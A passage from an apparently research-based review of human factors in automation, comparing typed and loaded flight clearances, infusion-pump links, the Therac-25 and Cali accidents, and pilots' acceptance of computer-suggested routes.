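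Those crews used the load function 74 percent of the time when it was available, and presumably typed the clearance in the rest of the time. Letsu-Dake and colleagues recommended making it more obvious when a message can be loaded, which suggests that some crews may not have noticed the option. They also recommended changes to the buttons and menus. A load key can't save much time if crews have to work out where it is and when it applies.

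Martin and colleagues found that crews took longer to answer messages that they could load. Ten airline crews flew a 747-400 simulator into San Francisco along three routes, once each with some of the clearances loadable and once with none. The average response time for all data link messages was 34.2 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for voice.

They offered two explanations for the longer times. Some crews may have looked harder at what the automation was about to enter, which would be encouraging because it would mean that loading prompted them to check. Many clearances were also only partly loadable, so crews had to work out which parts they still needed to enter themselves, and the extra time may have gone into dealing with the interface. Nobody planted faulty clearances in this experiment, so the times alone can't establish whether the crews were checking better.

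The messages that crews could load were the ones with route information, which may take longer to consider than a change of speed. The crews also followed their own airlines' procedures, which required both pilots to read or hear a message before accepting it, so they would have given it some attention whether or not they had to type it.

These experiments may disagree partly because the researchers stopped timing at different points. Waller timed the whole process, including data entry. Martin and colleagues stopped timing when the controller received the crew's acceptance, so they did not count any typing the crew did afterwards. If a crew loaded a route to look at it before accepting, however, that time did count. Loading could therefore lengthen the measured response time even if it shortened the whole task.

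The workload ratings fit this reading. Every four minutes, the pilots in Martin and colleagues' study pressed a key from 1 to 7 to rate how busy they were. The captains' ratings differed significantly between the two conditions, and manual entry was generally busier except on the route from the ocean, which left more time between messages. All the pilots said they liked being able to load clearances.

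### Having to type a route before judging it

A NASA simulation by Johnson, Lachter and colleagues, reported in *An Examination of Selected Datacom Options for the Near-Term Implementation*, resembles the storm route more closely. Eight two-person crews flew towards Louisville with a line of storms in the way and negotiated route changes with controllers. In some flights, they could load a route from the controller's message into the FMS. In others, the same kind of message arrived as plain text and they had to type the route in. In the rest, they could communicate only by voice.

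Crews tended to answer text-only clearances more slowly than loadable ones. The difference was consistent across crews and scenarios but not across controllers, of whom there were only four. Johnson and colleagues attributed the delay, generally less than a minute, to the keystrokes needed to reply and to pilots having to key in a route to find out whether it was acceptable.

The routes could include unnamed points, so a message might tell the crew to proceed to N3945W08635, a latitude and longitude. Few pilots could tell from those characters whether the point lay inside a storm. A crew with a loadable message could load the route into the FMS, see whether it was clear of weather, and then accept or reject it. A crew with a text message had to type the route in before they could see this, so here typing delayed the check it is supposed to encourage.

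Pilots rated their workload highest with text-only messages and lowest with voice. They also preferred voice to either kind of data link, unlike Hahn and Hansman's pilots, who had generally rated text and drawings above voice. The difference probably has more to do with who started the negotiation than with typing. Nearly three-quarters of the negotiations began with a request from the crew, usually to get around weather, and controllers could take a minute or two longer to answer a request by data link than by voice. Thirteen of the 16 pilots complained about the wait with text-only messages, and seven with loadable ones.

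Johnson and colleagues did not plant faulty routes. Crews rejected some of the controllers' proposals, which might have provided a substitute measure, but there were too few cases to compare the methods reliably. A software fault also froze the storms on the pilots' displays while they kept moving on the controllers' screens, so pilots and controllers sometimes based their arguments on different weather information.

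The procedure for text-only messages also had to allow for crews who typed too slowly. Each new route from the controller branched off the old one at a point about two minutes ahead of the aircraft. In case the crew had not finished typing in the route by then, the message included a direction to fly and the time to turn. A crew that fell behind could therefore be turning onto the new route before it had the whole route on the map.

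## Errors that typing adds and errors that loading adds

Most errors in entering a route by hand are slips in Norman's sense, because the pilot intended to enter it correctly.

A wrong key can move a waypoint many miles. *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022) describes an aircraft that was cleared to a point at 38 degrees north but was flying to one at 38 degrees 30 minutes, 30 nautical miles away. Cockpit abbreviations make such errors easier to make. In one naming convention, "5050N" means 50 degrees north, 50 degrees west, while "N5050" means a point half a degree further north.

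Pilots also pick the wrong item or leave a step out. AeroSafety World's *Data-Entry Errors Can Lead Aircraft Off Course* gives an example of each. A first officer selected the correct departure procedure, a published route out of an airport, but chose the wrong branch. Another crew entered a new clearance in the FMS but did not switch to the mode that would follow it. The aircraft flew through the new track and was 2.4 nautical miles off course before the crew noticed.

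To work out how often this happens, researchers need the total number of entries people made. Hospitals have better figures than airlines because they can count infusions. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, and nurses traditionally key in the settings. Skog, Rafie and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Smart Pump Interoperability on Errors in Intravenous Infusion Administrations*, compared running pumps with the prescribers' orders at three hospitals in San Diego. When nurses still keyed in the settings, 350 infusions included 13 wrong rates and 8 wrong doses, or 6 errors per 100 infusions.

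Other ways of counting give much lower rates. *Evaluation of the Effect of Smart Pump Interoperability on Infusion Errors* (VanHorn, Harris and colleagues, 2024) covers two children's facilities that gave 143,997 infusions in the first half of 2020. Their records showed 197 errors caught before the drug reached the patient, about 14 per 10,000 infusions, and 74 of these were misplaced decimal points. Over the same period, staff filed only 39 safety reports about pump errors, fewer than 3 per 10,000 infusions. The hospitals differed and so did the errors they counted, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that staff report only a small share of entry errors.

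Most of the aviation evidence consists of reports. Cardosi and Lennertz cite a review of 133 reported navigation and altitude events over the North Atlantic in 2020. Errors in entering, updating or deleting waypoints contributed to nine of them, or 7 percent. We can't calculate an error rate from this figure without knowing how many waypoints crews entered correctly.

### The letter R at Cali

On December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, was descending towards Cali, Colombia. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, an account of the accident's lessons, the arrival route in the flight management system (FMS) ran from the Tulua radio beacon to the Rozo beacon and on to Cali. A late change to the arrival then left the crew rushing their descent.

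Whenever a crew executed a direct route to a later point, the FMS dropped all the intermediate points from its displays. The Aviation Safety Network lists this design among the contributing factors. Tulua disappeared from the flight plan in this way, and SKYbrary's *B752, vicinity Cali Colombia, 1995* reports that neither pilot realized it was gone until they had passed it.

The captain decided to fly directly to Rozo, which he had to enter again. The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so he typed "R". But the FMS stored Rozo only under its full name, and "R" selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, 132 nautical miles away, with the same frequency and identifying letter. He executed the change, and the aircraft turned east towards Bogotá.

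Colombian investigators concluded, in findings that the FAA has republished, that the pilot executed the selection without verifying it or getting the other pilot's approval, both of which the airline's procedures required. Neither pilot checked how the entry had affected the flight path. They recognized the error and tried to recover too late. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 8,900 feet, killing 159 people. Four passengers survived.

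The captain typed the letter himself and then executed the change, so the aircraft turned only after a deliberate act. That act did not catch the error, because he did not check where the new route went before executing it. Comparing the entry with the chart would not have helped, since both showed an R. He needed to see that the beacon was in the wrong direction, the kind of error that the MIT pilots caught more often when a map showed them the new route.

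Waypoint names can still be ambiguous when a route is loaded rather than typed. *CPDLC Uplink Issue Caused by Duplicate 5LNC* (2026), a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, reports that some waypoints share the same five-letter name. In some cases the duplicates made routes load incorrectly from data link messages, and aircraft deviated from their clearances even though nobody had typed the wrong name.

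### Errors in American occurrence reports

Cardosi and Lennertz reviewed 370 oceanic occurrence reports and 3,796 reports of pilots deviating from clearances in cruise airspace, most of them from 2018 to mid-2021. They also read 85 reports that pilots submitted voluntarily between 2016 and 2021. The reports include errors in reading clearances, understanding them and entering them in the flight management system (FMS).

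The most common error with one kind of data link clearance came from misreading. A controller would tell a crew to stay at its present altitude, begin climbing at a certain time, and reach the new altitude by a later time. Crews often climbed immediately. In one case, a controller told a crew at 17:42 to begin climbing at 17:55, but the crew reported reaching the new altitude two minutes after the message. Cardosi and Lennertz think pilots were reacting to the familiar second part of the instruction. An earlier study had found that controllers sent "climb to reach" a given altitude by a given time 43 times as often as an instruction to start climbing at a given time.

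Other crews climbed to the altitude they had asked for instead of the one the controller had given. Some mistook a question about when they could accept a higher altitude for permission to climb to it. Many of the crews who misread a clearance had pressed wilco first, so that step had not caught the error. Loading also would not have helped a crew that misunderstood when to climb.

The typing errors are more varied. One first officer entered a waypoint incorrectly, and the aircraft turned east. Another crew bypassed a waypoint when they entered an arrival by hand because it was not in the FMS. In a third case, a pilot mistakenly selected a four-nautical-mile offset from the route, and neither pilot noticed. Cardosi and Lennertz point out that every digit of a long clearance is another opportunity for error.

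There were fewer examples of loading errors than of typing errors. One pilot explained that the crew had used a load option that "didn't take". Cardosi and Lennertz believe the occurrence reports underrepresent loading errors, which had come up at several meetings of the FAA's data link team, but they had no data on how often these errors happen. The small number of examples is therefore weak evidence that loading is safer than typing.

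Some pilots distrusted loading enough to undo it. In 2017, a crew flying towards San Francisco loaded a new route and compared it with a printout, but missed that the new route left out two waypoints. When they executed it, the aircraft turned directly towards a later point. They assumed that the load had gone wrong, steered back to the old course and rebuilt the old route by hand. The new route had loaded correctly, and the controller had wanted them to fly directly to the later point because of other traffic.

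Cardosi and Lennertz judge that typing is likely to cause more errors than loading on most aircraft. They are probably right about copying errors, but loading also lets a pilot enter a route without reading it. *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), from NASA's voluntary reporting system, ASRS, includes the case of a pilot who did not read the whole of a reroute message, loaded the route incorrectly and went off course.

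### What the load key leaves out

Pressing the load prompt often enters only part of a clearance, though it looks as if it will enter all of it. The best-documented problem occurs when a crew receives a partial reroute before takeoff. The message clears the aircraft along a new path to a certain waypoint, where it rejoins the route in its flight plan. Loading the message puts the new path in the FMS but can remove the departure procedure that the crew had already entered. The procedure's name appears further down in the message, but the pilot has to select the procedure again by hand, even if it has not changed.

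In August 2023, the FAA issued a safety alert about this, *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*. In 2022, twenty aircraft took off from Teterboro, New Jersey, and flew directly into the path of arrivals at nearby Newark. Controllers had to turn them away from other traffic. The FAA determined that the probable cause was that crews had not reloaded the departure procedure after a partial reroute. It did not report how many crews handled such reroutes correctly, so the error rate can't be calculated from these twenty cases.

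The wording of the messages added to the problem. AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* reports that some pilots took a partial reroute as permission to fly straight to the named waypoint. OPSGROUP, which publishes briefings for flight crews, describes a Boeing 777 crew who did this in New York. They received the change while taxiing and under pressure to depart. Loading it removed their departure procedure and left a route that matched their misreading, so looking at the FMS may have reassured them.

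A load can also fail more visibly. *In Flight USA* reprints a report from a crew whose clearance changed from one departure procedure to another. After they loaded the new clearance, the old procedure was still there, followed by a gap in the route. The crew realized from the gap that something was wrong, but they then made another error while entering the new procedure by hand.

Loading can overwrite settings unrelated to the reroute. A pilot commenting on OPSGROUP's article wrote that loading a new route on his aircraft erased the cruise altitude, which in turn erased the takeoff speeds, the departure runway and the wind data. He said that one keypress undid nearly an hour of preparation and that he would have preferred to change the one waypoint by hand. This is one pilot's account of one system, but it shows why counting keystrokes can overstate the work that loading saves.

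Arrivals have a similar problem. L3Harris (2026), the FAA's data link contractor, reminded crews in June that a message changing only the arrival procedure may still come with a load prompt, but pressing the prompt does not load the arrival. The message includes the words "MANUALLY LOAD ARRIVAL", so the crew has to follow the text and enter the arrival by hand, despite the prompt. L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook US Domestic En Route CPDLC* (2024) tells crews to reject a clearance if the FMS loads only part of the route and they cannot resolve the problem.

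Sometimes crews do not load the route at all. The FAA's *InFO 26005* (2026) reports that Gander, a Canadian control center for the North Atlantic, saw many more route messages that crews handled late or incorrectly after it changed its procedures in December 2024. About five minutes after a crew replies wilco, Gander asks it to confirm its assigned route. Some crews answered before loading the new route, in which case the FMS reports the old one, according to NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association. In these cases, the mismatch alerted controllers to an error they could not have seen from the wilco alone.

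IATA's *Gander CPDLC Route Clearance Uplinks* (2026), a bulletin from the airlines' trade association, instructs crews to load, review and execute the route before they send wilco, so wilco confirms that the FMS already has the route. OPSGROUP's *Gander's Bringing Back CPDLC Oceanic Reroutes* (2026) reports that on July 2, 2026, Gander resumed sending route changes by data link to aircraft approaching the ocean, after a period of giving them by voice.

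Typing errors tend to be scattered, since one pilot drops a digit and another picks the wrong arrival. Loading errors are more likely to recur, because many aircraft run the same software and receive messages in the same format. Cardosi and Lennertz describe controllers who saw numerous flights from one airline make the same wrong turn and suspected the airline's FMS database. A recurring error can put many aircraft in the wrong place, as at Teterboro, but engineers can also fix it for all of them at once, which they cannot do for mistyped digits.

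### Sending orders to infusion pumps

Some hospitals have linked their infusion pumps to patients' electronic records. The nurse scans a barcode, and the record system sends the order to the pump, which displays the settings for the nurse to review and accept. This is the pump's equivalent of gating, and the nurse's acceptance is the overt act. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* reports about 86 percent fewer keystrokes. An American hospital manager quoted in *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* said that all the nurse now had to do was click "yes, I accept, I accept".

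The link clearly reduces some entry errors. At VanHorn and colleagues' two facilities, errors caught before administration fell from 197 in 143,997 infusions (about 14 per 10,000) to 20 in 165,343 (about 1.2 per 10,000). Misplaced decimal points fell from 74 to 12. Before the link, nurses had sometimes programmed pantoprazole, a stomach-acid drug meant for short infusions, as a continuous infusion, which would have caused hundredfold overdoses. The link eliminated this error.

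The largest reported drop in errors comes from an Australian intensive care unit. *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chin and colleagues found unintended differences between the order and the pump in 360 of 1,727 infusions (21 percent) before the link and in 30 of 1,505 (2 percent) afterwards. Borrelli and colleagues work for Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps and also funded the San Diego study.

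The San Diego results were more modest. Skog and colleagues found that errors reaching the patient, counted together with cases where nurses bypassed the pump's drug library, fell from 41.1 to 32.4 per 100 infusions, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.12). Errors involving high-risk drugs fell from 12.8 to 6.8 per 100, a statistically significant drop. A year after the hospitals introduced the link, nurses still keyed in 111 of the 367 infusions observed, so the two methods can also be compared over the same period.

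| Error | Keyed in by hand (111 infusions) | Sent to the pump (256 infusions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rate | 5 (4.5 per 100) | 5 (2.0 per 100) |
| Wrong dose | 4 (3.6 per 100) | 2 (0.8 per 100) |
| Wrong drug library selection | 3 (2.7 per 100) | 7 (2.7 per 100) |

Wrong rates and doses were about three times as common when nurses keyed in the settings as when the link loaded them. Selecting the wrong entry in the pump's drug library was equally common with both methods, probably because the link removed most of the typing but nurses still had to choose the entry by hand for drugs with several uses. The numbers are small, though, and the infusions that nurses keyed in may have been more difficult.

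Skog and colleagues' overall comparison of the two methods favors the link much more strongly, but much of the difference comes from errors that have little to do with typing. For example, 46 of the errors they list under manual programming were cases where a doctor had ordered a drug but nobody had started the infusion, so there were no settings to mistype.

None of these studies randomly assigned nurses or wards to one method. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, reviewed five before-and-after studies of such links and rated all of them at serious risk of bias, mainly because they had no control group. Training or other changes at a hospital could explain some of the improvement. In San Diego, for example, errors involving expired drugs fell from 11 to 2, although the link does nothing to prevent them.

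The San Diego and Australian researchers looked for errors mainly by comparing the pump with the order. If a doctor orders the wrong dose and the link copies it correctly, the pump matches the order and the comparison reveals no error. The studies can therefore show that loading reduces copying errors, but not whether nurses became better or worse at noticing a bad order.

VanHorn and colleagues describe doctors ordering albumin, a blood protein, for children with a kidney disease. The doctors wanted the infusion to last more than two hours, but the record system filled in 30 minutes by default. If that order were sent to the pump without a typing error, the pump would still give the albumin at more than four times the intended rate.

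The link also introduced errors. Anesthetists sometimes selected the children's drug library for the sedative propofol when they needed the anesthesia library. One library measured the dose in milligrams per hour and the other in micrograms per minute, both per kilogram of body weight, so the pump received the wrong rate. In other cases, staff had adjusted a dose at the pump without recording the change. When the patient moved from the operating room to a ward and a nurse replaced the infusion, the system replaced the current dose with the last recorded one, which could be too low.

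Safety reports about paused infusions that nobody restarted also rose from none to six. But total safety reports fell from 39 to 29, even though the facilities gave more infusions in the second period.

### The return key on the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. People often cite the machine as an example of what happens when designers make data entry too easy, which is partly true.

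Operators set up part of the treatment by hand and then typed the values in at a console. The computer allowed treatment only if the typed values matched the manual settings. Operators complained that typing took too long. Leveson and Turner explain in a sidebar, *The Operator Interface*, that the manufacturer changed the software before installing the first machine so that operators could press return to copy the treatment-site data instead. They could then complete the entry with a quick series of returns.

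Retyping had given the computer two separate versions to compare. When the operator copied a value instead of retyping it, the two versions agreed automatically, so the comparison could no longer catch a mistake the operator had made in setting it. The screen could still display "verified" for copied values, but this was now little evidence that they had been set correctly.

Leveson and Turner write that the change played a part in several of the accidents, but the lost comparison does not seem to have been the main reason. In one accident scenario, described in slides from the Hebrew University, the operator typed X for X-rays, filled in the other fields, and then went back and changed the X to E for electrons. The operator then pressed the return key several times to reach the command line and turned on the beam. All of this took less than eight seconds.

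The software could miss a correction if the operator typed it quickly. Several of its tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so the result depended on which one ran first, a fault called a race condition. After the correction, the screen showed the intended treatment, so the operator would have found nothing wrong by checking it again.

The return key mattered because it let the operator work quickly. Retyping every value would probably have taken more than eight seconds, long enough for the software to register the correction. The delay, rather than any extra attention to the prescription, would have protected the patient. A fast typist might still have triggered the fault.

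Leveson and Turner criticize the change for trading safety for ease of use, but in their conclusion they call the user interface "really a side issue in the accidents". They put more weight on the software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practices. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had related software faults but injured nobody, because independent hardware blocked unsafe beams. The manufacturer had left some of those protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. After the recall in 1987, it added hardware safeguards, which did not depend on how fast the operator typed.

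## Why operators approve plans they should refuse

The crews who lost their departure procedure at Teterboro had loaded the new route themselves, and they could have found out from the flight management system (FMS) that the procedure was gone. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots notice such problems. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while answering air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict between what the automation was going to do and what the pilot or the flight needed.

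The automation needed the pilots' consent, but they often failed to detect the conflict, especially when short of time, and so neither refused the proposed action nor stepped in. Billings had warned about this kind of uninformed consent.

### Conflicts in the clearance and in its execution

Some of the conflicts lay in the clearance itself, and others in how the automation carried it out. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divide both groups further. A clearance can have an inappropriate goal, which conflicts with regulations or other constraints on the flight, or an impossible one, which conflicts with the aircraft's current state. The automation can do less than the pilot expects, do more, or do the task in a way the pilot did not expect or want.

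In the table, only the impossible clearance is Olson and Sarter's own example.

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The new route runs through a thunderstorm |
| Impossible goal | The clearance is to descend to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Automation does less than expected | Pressing the load prompt does not load the new arrival |
| Automation does more than expected | Loading a new route removes the departure procedure |
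| Automation does something different | The autopilot treats an angle of descent as a rate of descent |

Pilots did particularly badly with conflicts in how the automation carried out a clearance. They were most likely to miss these when the automation did more than they expected.

The storm route has an inappropriate goal, so it belongs to the group that pilots detected more easily. Hahn and Hansman's results for clearances into weather fit this pattern, but their pilots missed nearly half of the routing errors, which were also faults in the clearance. Pilots can see a storm on the radar display, but they have to work out for themselves that a route leads to the wrong airport.

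Thirty pilots each flew eight descents, which gave 240 chances to detect a conflict, many more than in the MIT experiments. But there were only eight different conflicts, so there can have been only a few of each kind, and one unusually obscure conflict could have lowered the score for its kind. The result for automation that does too much is still believable, because there is a good explanation for it.

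### Checking only what should have changed

Pilots can notice a conflict either by predicting what the automation should do and checking whether it does, or by seeing something on the display that catches their attention. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the dissertation this research comes from, found weaknesses in both, because pilots could not predict the automation well enough to know what to check, and the automation gave them poor feedback about its goals and actions.

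*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review written for the US Air Force, describes a case where both weaknesses matter. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight management systems delete all the height restrictions on the route, because the restrictions may not suit the new runway.

Suppose an arrival requires the aircraft to cross a waypoint at or above 10,000 feet, and the controller then assigns a different runway. The pilot enters the new runway, checks that the FMS has accepted it, and executes the change. The runway is correct, but the change has also deleted the altitude restriction, so the aircraft may cross the waypoint too low. Olson reports that pilots often do not check for this deletion because they do not expect it.

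If the FMS had instead kept the old runway, the pilot would probably have noticed at once, because he was checking the runway. Comparing the result with what he expected works well for finding a missing change but badly for finding an extra one, which could be anywhere in the route. The loss of the Tulua beacon from the flight plan at Cali was an extra change.

Olson describes this way of checking as a general habit in highly automated cockpits. Pilots there now look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all their instruments. This is efficient if their expectations are right, but research that Olson reviews found that pilots often misunderstand the automation. In one survey, most said that its actions had surprised them. Pilots may also fail to recall what they learned about a function when they need it, particularly if they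 seldom use it.

With no expectation to guide him, the pilot depends on the display to show him the extra change. The FMS can show only a small part of its information at a time, so to find a deleted restriction, he has to realize that he needs to look for it and then remember which page it is on. He may still miss it on the right page. In one simulator study that Olson cites, the page containing the information pilots needed was full of numbers that looked alike, and nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened it missed the error.

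The delay between an entry and its effect also makes errors harder to detect. A height restriction missing from a waypoint does not affect the aircraft's path until the descent reaches that waypoint, and by then the crew may be dealing with something else.

A pilot may have the right plan in mind and still authorize a different one, because his entry does not mean what he intended. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. In the autopilot mode that was active, the entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

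A pilot who approves a bad change may still be able to stop it once the aircraft responds, but the same poor feedback can make it hard to see what is wrong. As an Airbus A300 approached Nagoya in April 1994, the copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The automation used the pitch trim to raise the nose while the pilots used the elevator to continue descending. They could not work out why the aircraft was so hard to control, and its design did not let them override the autopilot by pushing on the control column. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

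### Trust in the controller and in the automation

Olson's dissertation also links poor detection with high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation. A pilot who trusts controllers to issue sound clearances has little reason to check whether a clearance suits the flight.

The effect of distrusting the automation is more surprising, since one might expect a suspicious pilot to check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so become worse at predicting it, or perhaps pilots who have trouble predicting it lose trust in it. Either way, telling pilots to be more suspicious would not show them where to look.

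### Suggestions from a flight-planning tool

Olson and Sarter's pilots had to judge what the automation would do with a controller's clearance. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an earlier experiment in which 30 airline pilots used a computer tool to reroute a flight around bad weather. The computer proposed the route, as the planning software does in the storm example.

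The tool drew routes on a map over the current weather or a one-hour forecast, and it calculated the time and fuel each route would need. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- In the sketching-only version, pilots built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in details such as altitudes and fuel.
- In the on-request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
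- The automatic version had all these functions, but the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case opened, with no turbulence or precipitation in the forecast.

The pilots worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. In the automatic version, Layton and colleagues told them they could accept the computer's route, keep the original or develop their own. For the first and third flights, the table shows how many of ten pilots chose the computer's route. For the second and fourth, it shows how many went round the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

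| Flight | Computer's suggestion | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable, but close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Good, with a tailwind | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Shorter, but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

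### How a suggestion changed what pilots considered

On the flight from Portland, a line of thunderstorms rose to 37,000 feet, above the aircraft's maximum altitude of 33,000. All 30 pilots decided to go around the northern end. The computer's route turned south soon after the DPR waypoint and passed close to the forecast position of the storm. Of the 20 pilots with the computer's help, 18 chose this route. Six of the ten who could only sketch routes stayed farther north. Differences this large between the versions would occur by chance less than four times in a thousand.

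The pilots who sketched had to decide which waypoint should follow DPR, so they zoomed in on a map that showed how close each possible leg came to the storm. They then began to consider what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. The 18 pilots who took the computer's route looked at it on a map of the whole country, often without displaying the airways, and decided it looked all right. They could have called up the same close view, but they did not need it because they had no choice to make at DPR.

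In Hahn and Hansman's experiment, sketching a route affected pilots' thinking, but there was no clear sign that typing in a clearance did. This may be because pilots who sketch have to choose each waypoint, which gives them a reason to look at the weather around it, whereas pilots who type copy waypoints that somebody else has chosen.

The suggestion also led pilots to explore fewer alternatives. Four of the ten who could only sketch worked out routes both north and south of the storm. None of the other 20 did, though some may have considered a southern route without drawing it. One pilot talked about the winds to the south before accepting the computer's northern route.

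All the routes that pilots chose on the flight from Portland were acceptable, so taking the computer's route was not an error. Layton and colleagues had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they had not foreseen that this would matter on that flight. They noted that, as designers, they had overlooked the same uncertainty as the pilots who received suggestions.

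On the flight from Oakland, some pilots chose a worse route when they had no suggestion. Ten pilots could only sketch their own routes, and four of them went south, where the storm looked smaller. They met headwinds, and their routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel than the northern one. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds at all.

Nine of the ten pilots with the on-request version went north, even though only three of them looked at the winds. They mostly got the better result because the computer had accounted for the winds, not because they had checked its suggestion well. Relying on the computer this way gives no protection when it lacks the relevant information.

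### The poor route to San Antonio

Layton and colleagues chose the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio because the computer's first suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms covered a large area, some rising to 43,000 feet. The suggested route went east, through a gap between two severe storms. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap as clear. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are changeable, and these two could have grown together.

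A pilot who relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation got a more reasonable route to the west. Asking for a perfectly smooth, dry flight therefore produced the riskier plan. The strict limits presumably ruled out the western route because some turbulence was forecast there, but did not penalize the eastern route for the chance that the forecast was wrong.

Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, compared with three who had the on-request version and one who could only sketch. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in their NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".

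The ratio is correct, but it is based on four pilots in one group and one in the other. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 30 percent probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. If one more pilot in the sketching-only group had chosen the eastern route, the ratio would have halved to two. The experiment's evidence that suggestions change how pilots plan is much stronger than its evidence that they quadruple the number of bad decisions.

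The fixed order of the cases also makes the result harder to interpret. Pilots with the automatic version had already received two sound suggestions when the poor one appeared, so its effect may partly reflect trust built up on the earlier flights. The order may also have made the test more realistic, because a tool that is usually right would give pilots the same kind of experience in service.

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out alternatives in detail on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of those who could only sketch and three of those with the on-request version. The automatic group therefore did not accept the eastern route blindly. Several who chose the computer's route had first drawn or requested a western one, but rejected it when they displayed the forecast turbulence and saw that it was moderate at some altitudes over the last third of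 the flight. They had no other alternative in mind, so they went back to the computer's suggestion.

Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. A person rejects an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other advantages and disadvantages. Turbulence was a particularly unhelpful criterion because the computer had already used it to select the eastern route, so a comparison based only on forecast turbulence was bound to favor that route. The pilots could have improved on the computer's suggestion by using what they knew about Texas thunderstorms, but those who accepted it showed no sign of considering how the storms on either side might develop.

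Planning without a suggestion did not always prevent this error. Of the pilots who could only sketch, one chose the eastern route. He zoomed in on the area around Denver and picked each waypoint by its distance from the nearest storms, without ever comparing the whole eastern and western routes. Choosing one leg at a time had encouraged caution on the flight from Portland, but here it led him into the gap. He later said the western route was clearly better. Another of these pilots went east around the whole storm area, which used 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

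Airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground and help crews change them on the way, also use such tools. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith and colleagues based their finding about early recommendations on both dispatchers and pilots. They also found that an early suggestion affects how people judge the alternatives, and that a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

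### Whether this is automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a computer's advice despite contrary evidence. The flight to San Antonio seems to be an example. Four pilots accepted the automatic version's route even though the map showed severe storms on both sides of it. At least one of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route, so he had not needed more information to see that it was better.

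Layton and colleagues called labels such as "overreliance" shallow because designers can't learn from them which part of the tool misled the pilot. On the flight from Portland, pilots who were given a suggestion accepted it after a brief look at a map of the whole country. On the flight to San Antonio, they examined alternatives but rejected the best one because of a single fault. An instruction to consider alternatives might have helped on the first flight, but it would have done little on the second, where nearly all the pilots with the automatic version were already considering them.

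Many of the errors in Olson and Sarter's experiment do not fit the definition well either. A pilot who never notices that the FMS has deleted a height restriction has not weighed any contrary evidence, and he may distrust the computer as much as anyone. His attitude to the computer's advice can't make much difference until he sees the deletion.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) deals with AI systems that help pilots choose another airport when a flight cannot reach its destination, for example because of bad weather or a medical emergency. It links inappropriate reliance on AI to designs that center on giving the user a finished recommendation. Layton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from much simpler software that used no machine learning. The trouble came from when the suggestion appeared and which choices it took away from the pilot.

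### Pilots who refused the poor plan

Six of the ten pilots who had the automatic version of the computer's help refused the poor route to San Antonio, as did seven of the ten who had the on-request version. People who work with such tools every day can be selective too. The magazine Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32 percent of the suggestions from a route-planning program called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020.

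That figure shows that dispatchers do not accept suggestions automatically, but some of the 68 percent they did not accept may have been good. Dispatchers are also already planning a route when Flyways alerts them to a possible improvement, such as a small change that would give a better wind and save seven minutes. They may therefore have their own plan to compare with the suggestion, whereas pilots with the automatic version saw the computer's route before they had planned anything.

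The 30 pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Their performance had no apparent relationship to the amount or type of their flying experience, or to their experience with computers. With only ten pilots in each group, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, but experience clearly did not guarantee that a pilot would catch the poor route.

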